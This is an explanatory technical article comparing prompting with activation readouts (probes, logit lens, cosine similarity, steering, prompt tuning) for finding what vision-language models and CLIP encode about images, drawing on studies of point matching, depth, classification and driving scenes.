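# Reading what vision and multimodal models know from their activations, compared with prompting

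## How prompts, probes and direct readouts work

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. One way to find out what it has picked up from an image is to ask it. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also read its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer while producing an answer. The two methods often give different results.

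Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared prompting with a direct readout on a matching task. The model gets two pictures of the same scene, taken from different viewpoints or in different light. A dot marks one point in the first picture, and the model must choose the matching point from four dots labelled A to D in the second. When prompted, a VLM built on DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on images alone, chose correctly 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. For the direct readout, the researchers compared the vectors that DINOv2 had computed at each dot and picked the lettered dot whose vector was most similar to that of the dot in the first picture. This was right 82% of the time, using the same encoder weights as the VLM.

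### From image to answer

Most open VLMs have the same three parts in sequence, starting with a vision encoder. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 336 by 336 pixels makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch vector with information from the others, so the vector for a patch showing a wheel can come to encode that the wheel belongs to a truck.

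A small network called the projector then maps these features into the input space of a language model. Its output vectors, called visual tokens, take places in the language model's input as words do. InternVL3.5-2B, one of the small VLMs that Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, has about 300 million parameters in its encoder, 12.6 million in its projector and roughly 2 billion in its language model. Some designs depart from this simple chain, such as Qwen3-VL, which has four projectors that feed features from four different depths of the encoder into the language model.

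The language model processes the visual tokens and the question as one sequence. An output layer then uses the last layer's activation at the last position to give a score to every token (a word or a piece of one) in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how the answer begins. Each position in the sequence can draw only on earlier ones. When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the activations at the visual tokens are therefore the same whatever the user asks, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*.

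### Three things called a prompt

A prompt for a VLM is a text question or instruction given with an image. For example, Theodoridis and colleagues asked "Which of the truck's blinkers is on?" and listed the permitted answers.

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. It classifies an image by comparing vectors rather than generating text. The user in effect defines the classifier by writing a prompt for each class, usually the class name in a stock phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The predicted class is the one whose text vector is closest to the image vector.

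An image or video generator takes an instruction, a first frame to continue, or both. It outputs pixels, which somebody then has to score.

The possible causes of a failure therefore depend on the type of model. A VLM's wrong answer can come from any of its three parts or from the wording of the question. CLIP may fail because the text vector for the name is poor, even if the image vector is fine. A generator may represent a scene well but draw it badly.

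### Reading the activations

The simplest trained readout is the linear probe. It takes an activation $h$ from a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed throughout, and computes

$$y = Wh + b.$$

For classification, a softmax function turns the entries of $y$ into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples, and the experimenter then scores the probe on examples left out of training. For example, Theodoridis and colleagues used a driving simulator to render street scenes with and without a pedestrian, keeping everything else identical. They trained each probe on 400 images per class and tested it on 50 per class from a simulated town that was not in the training set.

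The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted probes at successive layers of image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the probe's error on ImageNet's thousand classes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the way. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but layers can discard some information and leave the rest in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump, the raw bytes printed as digits. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger quickly only from the photograph. On handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network already reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a probe's score means little without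 a baseline such as a control task, in which the same probe has to learn arbitrary labels.

A linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear readout recovers. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output network in place of the usual linear layer. That network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Whether a property is decodable, meaning recoverable from the activations, therefore depends on the readout, and researchers who claim decodability have to name the readout they used.

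An attention probe addresses another limit. An image yields hundreds of patch vectors, while a linear probe needs a single vector. The attention probe learns which patches to weight. In its simplest form it trains one query vector $u$, scores each patch vector $x_i$ against it, and classifies the weighted average:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top u)}{\sum_k \exp(x_k^\top u)}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i x_i, \qquad y = Wz + b.$$

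How much attentive probing improves on linear probing depends heavily on how the encoder was trained. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compared the two on ImageNet. An attentive probe with 32 queries raised accuracy only from 85.2% to 85.6% for a large DINOv2, but from 67.7% to 75.6% for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, and from 32.7% to 57.0% for the image generator DiT. Linear probing alone would therefore greatly understate how useful DiT's features are for classification.

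A training-free readout needs no labels at all. The matching task used cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

and took the lettered dot with the highest value. Since nothing is learned, the readout cannot have picked up the task from its training data, which makes a success easy to interpret. The price is that the answer must already take the form of a similarity. Finding the odd object out among several pictures fits (choose the image least similar to the rest on average). Depth does not, and Fu and colleagues had to train a decoder for it. The same arithmetic can put words to a visual token: *LatentLens* (2026) describes a method that compares the token with the language model's own word vectors and takes the nearest ones as labels.

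The logit lens also produces words. It applies the language model's output layer, a matrix $W_U$, to an activation from an earlier layer, after the usual normalisation:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}[h]\,W_U.$$

A softmax over the result gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a visual token, these probabilities show which words, such as "cat" or "bottle", are most likely for that part of the image. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) calls it surprising that this works, because the technique suits activations trained to predict the next word, and visual tokens have no next word to predict.

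The lens gives distorted readings even in text-only models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in one model it favoured some words over others by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, relative to the model's real output. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, first passes $h$ through a learned correction $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. The correction is trained to reproduce the model's own final predictions, so nothing in its training rewards learning the task from outside labels. Veikherman and colleagues instead used only ranks, such as whether "yellow" comes above "red" and "blue" inside the box around a car. A probe on these ranks detected colours in the VLM LLaVA with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for a probe on the lens's raw probabilities.

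### Which layer, and which patches

Every readout involves two choices that can reverse its result. One is pooling, which combines many patch vectors into one. Averaging over all patches destroys the layout of the image. Theodoridis and colleagues show the effect with the truck's blinkers. They report accuracy corrected for guessing, $(a - c)/(1 - c)$ for accuracy $a$ and chance level $c$, so that 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. A linear probe on averaged patches from the vision encoder could barely tell the left blinker from the right. When they instead averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two vectors, corrected accuracy for trucks 5 metres away rose to around 85% in the model Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL. The encoder had therefore preserved the layout across its patches, although no single patch encoded "left".

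Selecting the patches by hand gives a readout extra information. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) includes a readout that averages only the patches in an annotated target region. This readout serves as an upper bound, since the annotation isn't available in ordinary use.

The choice of layer matters as much. For the same blinkers at short range, the score of the probe on averaged activations (joined, inside the language model, with the last token's activation) jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. Someone who had probed only the encoder would have concluded that the property was absent. The deepest layer isn't always the best choice either. Fu and colleagues found that, on two of their tasks, the signal from DINOv2's features persisted through the language model but dropped sharply in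 the final layer, perhaps because that layer has to produce a word. Veikherman and colleagues found that no single layer suits all attributes and models. A practical approach is to try many layers and choose the best one on validation images, because choosing it on the test images inflates the score.

### Changing the model

Three other methods intervene in the model's computation. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights of a linear probe can serve as $v$. When Theodoridis and colleagues steered Ovis2.5 away from "pedestrian present" and asked for a brief description, the model no longer mentioned the person walking across the road but still mentioned the red barn and the cornfields. The steering also changed a stop sign to a yield sign in the description. Steering along the probes' directions for which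 way a pedestrian or bicycle was heading did not have the expected effect.

Prompt tuning trains a few input vectors that act as a prompt while the model stays frozen. These vectors don't have to correspond to words, so the method tests whether a better prompt could have produced the right answer. Fu and colleagues trained 1, 5 or 10 of them on 1,000 examples per task, and performance improved little.

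LoRA alters the network itself by replacing a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has low rank, and training only $B$ and $A$. Because this changes the activations too, a gain from LoRA shows what the model can learn with a little training, and is weaker evidence about what the frozen model contained. Researchers can still use LoRA to locate a fault. Fu and colleagues did this by giving the encoder, the projector and the language model equal numbers of trainable parameters in turn and comparing the gains.

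### Four claims about one wrong answer

Suppose a truck's left blinker is lit and a VLM answers "right". Four claims about the case are easy to run together.

1. The information is in the input. Looking at the picture settles this, or building it in a simulator. At long range a blinker may cover too few pixels for any method to succeed.
2. The information is decodable. Probes, cosine similarity and the logit lens bear on this claim. A failure counts only against the readout, layer and pooling that the experimenter tried.
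3. The model uses it. This takes an intervention: steer along the direction, or delete the visual tokens that cover the object, and see whether the output changes.
4. The model reports it. Prompting measures this and nothing earlier in the chain. Even a right answer can be a lucky guess, and when Fu and colleagues gave their VLMs blank images, the spread of answers over the options hardly changed.

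The probe-answer gap is the accuracy of a readout minus the accuracy of the model's prompted answer on the same task. Theodoridis and colleagues measured it strictly, with probes on the last token's final activation, the same vector that produces the first word of the answer. On the blinkers at 5 metres, InternVL3.5's answers were close to chance while the probe was close to perfect. They call this a cognitive failure, or a perceptual failure if the probe also does badly.

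A gap can make the readout look better than it is, though. A trained probe learns from hundreds of labelled examples of the task, while the prompted model gets none. Prompt tuning and LoRA help reduce this advantage. Many readouts are also given the location. In the matching task, the cosine comparison starts from the coordinates of the dots, which the VLM has to find in the picture.

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often VLMs answer wrongly even though their activations contain the evidence for the right answer. They asked about the colour, material and shape of objects in photographs, and for each wrong answer used a probe to check for both the object and its true attribute. The probe found the evidence in 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because a probe can give false positives, they also computed a lower bound. If the probe fails to find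 the evidence in a fraction $p$ of the errors, and in a fraction $q$ of the same images after noise has degraded the object, then the evidence was present in at least $1 - p/q$ of the errors. This assumes that the probe fails to find the evidence at least as often when it is truly absent as it does under the noise. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

They describe this evidence as encoded but not successfully used. Their figures show that the evidence was decodable and the answer was wrong, but the model may have used the evidence and something else may have outweighed it. To test whether the evidence was used, they strengthened the attention from the text to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with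 detectable evidence remained, so too little attention to the right region can be only part of the cause.

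## Classifying images with CLIP by class names and by trained classifiers

Prompting and probing are easier to compare in CLIP than in a VLM, because CLIP has no language model between the image features and the answer. Classifying by class names and classifying with a trained classifier both use the output of the same frozen image encoder, so a difference in accuracy mostly comes from how each method uses that output.

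### Two ways to draw a boundary

In each batch, CLIP's training pulled the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption and pushed it away from the vectors of the other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP scores its vector $x$ against the text vector $t_c$ of each class prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", scaled to length 1:

$$s_c = \frac{t_c^\top x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

The class with the highest score wins. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it uses no labelled images of the classes.

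The length $\lVert x \rVert$ is the same for every class, so leaving it out doesn't change which class scores highest. The remaining scores, $t_c^\top x$, form a linear classifier $Wx + b$, where the rows of $W$ are the text vectors and $b = 0$. A linear probe has the same form but learns $W$ and $b$ from labelled images. The probe could therefore learn any boundary that a set of prompts can produce, as well as many that no set of prompts produces.

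Suppose an encoder gave only two numbers per image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the prompts for "crow" and "raven" had the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An image then scores $x_1$ for crow and $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ for raven, so the answer is "raven" whenever $x_2 > 0.5x_1$. A probe trained on the six images below could instead learn the boundary $x_2 = 0.8x_1$.

| Image vector | True class | Crow score | Raven score | Answer from prompts | $x_2 - 0.8x_1$ | Answer from trained line |
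|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | crow | 5 | 3.8 | crow | −3 | crow |
| (5, 3) | crow | 5 | 5.4 | **raven** | −1 | crow |
| (4, 3) | crow | 4 | 4.8 | **raven** | −0.2 | crow |
| (5, 5) | raven | 5 | 7.0 | raven | 1 | raven |
| (4, 4) | raven | 4 | 5.6 | raven | 0.8 | raven |
| (3, 4) | raven | 3 | 5.0 | raven | 1.6 | raven |

The prompts misclassify two of the three crows, although the features separate the two species perfectly. Better wording might fix this. If another raven prompt had the vector (0.22, 0.98), the boundary between the text vectors would fall almost exactly on the trained line. However, the trained line was fitted to only six images and may well misclassify a seventh. Prompts avoid this risk of overfitting because they aren't fitted to the images.

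### OpenAI's comparison in 2021

When OpenAI's researchers introduced CLIP in 2021, they ran both methods on 27 datasets. Their probes were logistic regressions trained on each dataset's full training set, from 1,000 images for the smallest to 1.28 million for ImageNet. These are some of the scores for the largest CLIP model, in per cent:

| Dataset | Class names | Linear probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
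| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pets) | 93.5 | 95.1 | 1.6 |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 93.8 | 95.9 | 2.1 |
| General objects (ImageNet) | 76.2 | 85.4 | 9.2 |
| Flower species (Flowers-102) | 78.3 | 99.2 | 20.9 |
| Aircraft models (FGVC Aircraft) | 37.2 | 71.6 | 34.4 |
| Number of objects (CLEVR) | 24.8 | 60.3 | 35.5 |
| Land use from satellites (EuroSAT) | 59.6 | 98.1 | 38.5 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 52.3 | 92.4 | 40.1 |
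| Distance to the nearest vehicle (KITTI) | 21.9 | 69.2 | 47.3 |

The probe scored higher on all 27 datasets, by about 17 points on average. Besides its labels, it had one small advantage, which was that it read the image encoder's features just before the last matrix maps them into the space shared with text. It could therefore use any information that matrix discards.

The difference in accuracy between the prompts and the probe is small for things that people photograph and name in captions, such as pets and food, but large when the class is a number, a distance or a phrase like "red and white triangle with black right curve approaching warning". On KITTI, which has four classes, the prompts did worse than random guessing, while the probe was right more than two thirds of the time.

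A side experiment gives more direct evidence that the text is often at fault. The researchers trained one small CLIP model on photographs from Flickr and another on an equally large sample of their usual web data. On flower species, linear probes scored 94.4% for the Flickr model and 89.8% for the other, so both had good image features. With class names, the scores were 48.6% and 21.7%. Training on Flickr data therefore more than doubled the accuracy from class names but raised linear-probe accuracy by less than five points. The researchers suspected that Flickr has more pictures of flowers.

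### Rewording the prompt

A class name alone can be ambiguous, since "crane" can mean a bird or a machine and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. OpenAI's researchers found that writing "A photo of a" before the name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. Averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. For narrower datasets, they included the subject in the prompt, as in "a photo of a persian, a type of pet".

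Wording still affects accuracy in newer models. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested SigLIP 2, a pair of encoders built on the same principle as CLIP. With ImageNet's original class names and no template, it classified 81.1% of images correctly. OpenAI's revised names raised this to 83.5%, and averaging eight templates raised it to 85.1%. The template "a [class name] in a video game" did worse on its own than the plain name, but including such odd templates in the average improved accuracy.

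Volkov and colleagues also calculated that SigLIP 2 would score 90.0% if the best template for each class could be picked in hindsight. Part of that figure is probably an artefact. For the class "polecat", the best template was "a origami polecat", which scored 84% against 52% for the runner-up, although ImageNet has no images of origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that class are labelled correctly, so the winning template may just be the one that best matches the labelling errors.

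### Labels against no labels

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the probe has the advantage of learning from labelled examples. The EuroSAT probe was trained on 10,000 labelled satellite pictures, which taught it, among other things, what the makers of the dataset meant by "permanent crop land". Some of its lead may therefore come simply from having labels.

OpenAI's researchers found that a linear probe on CLIP's features needed four labelled images per class to match the average accuracy of classifying by class names across 20 datasets. With only one image per class it did worse, since a single photograph of a dog on a beach doesn't show whether the label refers to the dog or the beach. The number needed to match class names on each dataset had a median of 5.4 per class and ranged up to 184. On ImageNet it was 16, or 16,000 images in total. On EuroSAT and Flowers-102,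 the probe did better than class names with a single image per class.

The objection is stronger on some datasets than on others. Ten labelled satellite pictures can't teach a classifier much about farming, so if a classifier trained on them beats the class names on thousands of new pictures, the features must already have grouped the land types well. On ImageNet, a trained classifier needs many labels to match the class names, so the case that the text is failing is much weaker.

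Matching the accuracy of class-name prompts takes even more labelled images with a simpler classifier. Volkov and colleagues used $k$ nearest neighbours, which finds the $k$ labelled images whose vectors are most similar to the new image's and takes their most common label. For SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, accuracy was 46.6% with one labelled image per class, 77.5% with twenty and 84.3% with 250, compared with 85.1% from prompts. It took about 500 per class to pass the prompts, and the whole training set gave 86.6%.

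Label errors may explain part of nearest neighbours' lead over prompts. Volkov and colleagues cite an estimate that around 20% of ImageNet's labels have problems, and a readout that uses the training labels can learn labelling habits that also appear in the test labels. On a subset of the test images with more reliable labels, nearest neighbours' lead for SigLIP 2 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.1. For OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, prompts scored higher, at 93.4% against 93.1%. The subset also contains easier images, which leaves less room for any difference.

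The comparison can also be made fairer by using labels to tune the prompt. CoOp and CoCoOp, two methods that Volkov and colleagues describe, apply prompt tuning to the words around the class name, using a small set of labelled images. In the crow and raven example, this moves the text vectors until the boundary falls in the right place. A fair test of the features would compare such a learned prompt with a probe trained on the same labels. But a learned prompt is itself partly a probe, because it is fitted to labels. If it does well, a good text vector exists, but a user might still never find words that produce it.

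### Which activations the classifier reads

CLIP's training compared captions only with the final image vector, so a class name can't be matched directly with activations from earlier in the encoder. A probe can be trained on activations from any layer, and work from 2026 shows that the usual choice, the end of the last layer, is often not the best.

Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, built an attention probe that chooses among layers. Besides its patch vectors, a typical image encoder has a CLS token, an extra vector that gathers a summary of the whole image. A standard linear probe reads this token at the last layer. The new probe takes two vectors from each of the $L$ layers: the CLS token $h_\ell$ and the average of the patches $\bar h_\ell$. With a single attention head, it computes

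$$z = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\alpha_\ell\, V h_\ell + \beta_\ell\, V \bar h_\ell\right),$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $\alpha_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell$ come from attention and add up to 1. A linear classifier then reads $z$. For an encoder with 12 layers the probe has to weigh only 24 vectors, while an attention probe on the last layer's patches has to weigh about 200.

Across 20 datasets and nine encoders, including three sizes of CLIP, the new probe was on average 5.54 points more accurate than the standard linear probe. Some of this gain must come from the extra trainable weights, but not all of it, since on the three mid-sized encoders the new probe also had a higher median gain than an attention probe restricted to the last layer's patches. The gains were largest for images unlike those the encoder was trained on. The probe gave more weight to late layers for ordinary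 photographs, and this weight shifted to intermediate layers, especially their patch averages, for specialised images. Where the answer depended on a small region of the image, attention over patches still added information that was lost in Ciernik and colleagues' averages.

How well a probe works also depends on where within a layer it reads. A transformer layer runs attention and then a feed-forward network (two matrices with a nonlinear function between them), and adds both results to a running vector called the residual stream. Probes normally read the residual stream. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 90,000 probes, covering eight places in every layer of 15 image encoders on 18 datasets. CLIP was not among the encoders. The best place was inside the feed-forward network, right after the nonlinear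 function, in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of encoder and dataset, while the residual stream was best in 5.9%.

They call the resulting gains "oracle" gains because they picked these best places on the test set. They also tested always reading the feed-forward activation in the last layer, which requires no search. This beat the usual readout in 63.7% of the combinations. For encoders with 307 million parameters, the average gain ranged from 0.4 points for DINOv3 to 2.3 for an encoder trained on labelled images. The activation usually has more dimensions than the residual stream, so the probe has more weights to fit, which may explain part of the gain.

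As with the fused layers, the gains appeared mainly on hard, unfamiliar data. Odonnat and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between a dataset's average probe error and the oracle gain. With DINOv2, the usual readout got 99.6% on Flowers-102, and the best place added only 0.1 points. On Quickdraw, a collection of doodles, the usual readout got 59.6%, the fixed rule added 3.5 points and the best place added 8.4. Heavier blur or noise in the test images moved the best layer earlier. Class names also tend to do badly on data like EuroSAT, doodles and microscope slides, so a probe on the last layer probably understates how much of the needed information the encoder has.

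### Classifying from a generative model's attention heads

VLMs that answer in text can be surprisingly poor at classification, sometimes worse than the much smaller CLIP. Mitra, Huang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, read the class from inside such models instead. Each layer of the language model has many attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in parallel, and each head outputs its own vector. The method uses the heads' vectors at the last token of the input and about 20 labelled examples per class:

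1. For each head, average its vectors over the examples of each class. This gives one centroid per class.
2. Classify the examples with each head alone, by picking the centroid with the highest cosine similarity, and keep the 20 heads that get the most right.
3. For a new image, let each of these heads pick its nearest centroid, and take the majority vote.

The model's weights stay as they are. For comparison, Mitra and colleagues prompted the same models without examples, prompted them with four examples in the input, and fine-tuned them with LoRA on the same labelled data. ImageNet questions had 16 options and the others four. The results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with SigLIP (the predecessor of SigLIP 2) for reference, were, in per cent:

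| Method | EuroSAT | Pets | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 66.5 | 88.1 | 92.5 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| Prompt with four examples | 47.1 | 63.9 | 49.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| LoRA | 85.0 | 96.8 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| Attention heads | 86.7 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| SigLIP with class names | 63.9 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

Comparing the heads with the LoRA row reduces the problem of unequal labels, because the fine-tuned model saw the same examples and still answered in text. On EuroSAT the heads beat the plain prompt by 20.2 points but LoRA by only 1.7, so most of the gap closes once the answering model gets labels too. On flowers, LoRA closed only about half of the 16.4-point gap. Results for the other model tested, Qwen2-VL-7B, were similar, except that LoRA was slightly ahead on pets.

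Putting labelled examples in the prompt made the models perform much worse. Mitra and colleagues suspect that training the models to follow instructions damaged their ability to learn from examples in the input. If so, the drop isn't evidence about what the models represent.

With so few labels, a more flexible classifier isn't necessarily more accurate. Replacing the centroids with a small trained network on the same heads lowered accuracy on EuroSAT from 86.7% to 83.1%, and using nearest neighbours instead lowered it to 78.1%.

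The language model may be unnecessary for plain image classification. Centroids computed from SigLIP's image vectors, using the same number of examples, reached 88.2% on EuroSAT, slightly more than the heads. The heads have a clearer advantage when the label depends on both an image and a question. NaturalBench pairs two similar images with two questions and gives credit only if all four answers are right. On it, the heads scored 35.1%, LoRA 32.4% and the plain prompt 27.0%, while the better of two few-shot classifiers built on SigLIP's separate image and text vectors scored 6.8%.

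## Matching points and judging depth with the encoder and with the whole model

Classifying a picture requires naming it, and the naming can go wrong even when the image features are good. Fu and colleagues chose six tasks that depend little on names. The tasks require comparing places, surfaces or shapes, so the language model's knowledge of the world should help little.

They ran the tasks on four encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. They also ran them on four VLMs, each of which connected one of the encoders to Vicuna 1.5, an open chat model, through a small projector. Training had changed only the projector, so each encoder had the same weights inside the VLM as it had alone.

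### Six tasks and their readouts

Three of the tasks use the dot-matching format described earlier. The two pictures show the same scene (low-level matching), two objects of the same kind, such as two cats (semantic correspondence), or two objects with parts that serve the same purpose, such as handles (object affordance). The VLM gets both pictures joined into one image, while the readout again compares patch vectors from the encoder's last layer by cosine similarity. In semantic correspondence, the readout works only if the encoder gives similar vectors to matching parts, such as the ear tips of two cats that may look quite different.

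The 3D task shows three or four pictures, all but one of the same object from different angles. The readout picks the picture whose CLS token is, on average, least similar to those of the others.

In the art task, the model has to say which of two paintings shares the style of a third. Comparing patches at the same position would be useless here, because two Impressionist paintings can have entirely different layouts. The readout uses a Gram matrix instead. If $F$ has one row per feature and one column per patch, then

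$$G = FF^\top, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}F_{jp}.$$

Each entry measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ occur together across the painting. Shuffling the patches leaves the sum unchanged, so $G$ captures texture but not layout. The readout picks the painting whose matrix differs least from the reference's.

The depth task asks which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera, and it was the only one of the six tasks that needed a trained decoder. Fu and colleagues used indoor pictures with known depths to train a decoder that reads four layers of the frozen encoder and outputs a depth for every pixel. They then compared the average depth in the two boxes. This method may understate what the encoder represents, because the boxes include some background, such as the gaps between chair legs. But training on labelled depths also gave this task's readout an advantage that the other five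 didn't have.

### Scores with and without the image

The table shows DINOv2's scores in per cent. The last column shows the average drop from readout to VLM across all four encoders, in percentage points.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder readout | VLM | VLM, blank image | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 45.5 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 15.2 |
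| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| Depth | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 21.7 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 22.5 |
| 3D odd one out | about 33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 22.4 |

The readout beat the VLM on every task and with every encoder. From readout to VLM, semantic correspondence and object affordance dropped by fewer points than depth, although Fu and colleagues write that depth dropped the least. Depth did drop least as a share of the readout's score, losing about a quarter, while low-level matching lost two thirds. The small drops don't mean that the VLMs did well. The semantic readouts averaged only 43%, so a VLM that guessed would have scored just 18 points lower.

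The blank-image column is a blind baseline, which measures how well the model does from the question alone. On depth, the VLM scored 59.7% with a blank image, which is better than guessing, perhaps because some kinds of object usually stand nearer the camera than others. With the real image it scored 65.3%, which is 5.6 points higher, whereas the encoder's readout was 29 points above the blind score.

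Blind baselines also help explain how a VLM can do worse than guessing. On object affordance, the VLM scored 15.5% with the pictures and 15.4% without them. A model that prefers certain letters whatever the picture shows will score as often as those letters happen to be right, which can be less than a quarter of the time. Fu and colleagues measured this preference as the total variation distance between the model's answers and the correct ones,

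$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of questions on which the model answers with letter $k$ and $q_k$ is the share on which $k$ is correct. If a model says "A" 75% of the time and A is correct 25% of the time, at least half its answers must be wrong. In general, the share of wrong answers can't be smaller than TV. The distance was 0.52 for object affordance and 0.49 for low-level matching, so the preference for certain letters alone kept accuracy at or below about 50% on both.

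A model's answer can ignore the picture even when the encoder has captured the relevant information. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 images on which the answer of Qwen3-VL, a much newer model, barely depended on the picture. Linear probes on the vision encoders of six VLMs still reached 72% to 79% on these images, compared with 86% to 91% on images that did affect the answer. The ignored images were therefore somewhat harder for the encoders too.

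The encoders also ranked differently by VLM score. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, yet the VLM built on it was the best on none. Developers have chosen encoders by comparing finished VLMs, and such comparisons had favoured encoders trained with text, like CLIP. However, most of the VLM scores here are so close to the blind ones that their order may be mostly noise, which makes them poor evidence for or against any of the encoders.

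All of these were older open models. Fu and colleagues also tested Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder for use in the VLM, and the readouts again generally did better. Newer models have narrowed the gap on at least one task. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) measured 77% for Qwen3-VL-8B on point matching, using pictures from the same collection as the low-level task.

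Joining the pictures into one image could also have hurt the older VLMs, especially because the joined image was only 224 pixels high. To check this, Fu and colleagues gave the 3D task to three models that accept several images separately. LLaVA-NeXT scored 34% and Phi-3 32%, about the level of guessing. Qwen-VL scored 43%, and 45% with one worked example. Separate images may help some models, but all three remained well below the 60% that DINOv2 reached alone.

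### Whether the features get lost on the way

Fu and colleagues repeated their readouts on the visual tokens at every layer to test whether the projector or the language model destroys the visual information before the model answers. Accuracy fell little, apart from the drops in the last layer described earlier. With the ImageNet-trained encoder, the art-style readout became more accurate in the later layers of the language model, although the VLM's answers were right only 53% of the time.

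Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined what the text can draw from the image. In attention, each position has a key, which determines how much other positions attend to it, and a value, which is the content they receive. Later words can therefore use the values at the visual tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a nearest-neighbour readout of semantic correspondence placed 36.9% of points correctly from the projector's output and 46.1% from the best values in the language model. The original SigLIP encoder, before it was trained as part of the VLM, reached 41.6%. The 46.1% is somewhat inflated because it is the highest score across all layers and attention heads, but it gives no sign that the language model was destroying the information.

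The best values came from the early and middle layers. Performance on matching improved in layers 7 to 10 and then declined steadily, while performance on outlining objects peaked around layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. Some of what remained in the late layers was harmful. Liu and colleagues raised the model's score on a test of hallucinated objects from 78.1 to 81.2 by stopping the text in the last ten layers from attending to image keys that hardly varied from picture to picture.

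They also compared the values with the model's answers question by question. On 234 questions about art style, the model was right 53.8% of the time. On another 33.3%, the model was wrong but the values gave the right answer. Liu and colleagues emphasise this figure, but each question had two options, so random guessing would have corrected about half of the model's errors, or 23% of the questions. The values' overall accuracy is better evidence. It works out at 81%, 27 points above the model's accuracy. On questions about visual similarity, the same calculation gives a lead of 12 points.

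### Whether a better prompt would help

The questions in these tests were already explicit. The semantic correspondence question included an explanation that the left ear tip of one cat corresponds to the left ear tip of another. Some other wording might still have worked, and trying more prompts by hand cannot rule that out.

Prompt tuning searches more widely, since its vectors don't have to correspond to words. Fu and colleagues put the vectors $p_1, \dots, p_k$ in front of the question and trained them to minimise

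$$-\log P(\text{correct answer} \mid p_1, \dots, p_k, \text{image}, \text{question})$$

over 1,000 examples of each task. Ten such vectors could reproduce the effect of any ten-token instruction put in the same place, if training found the right values. Even so, the small gain hardly grew beyond the first vector, and the results remained well below those of the readouts.

Fu and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity isn't the bottleneck. Their experiment makes it unlikely that the models just lacked a short instruction, but it didn't test longer instructions or worked examples, and training can fail to find a good solution even when one exists. A small gain also doesn't prove that the model used the picture better, since the trained vectors could raise the score by correcting the model's preference for certain letters.

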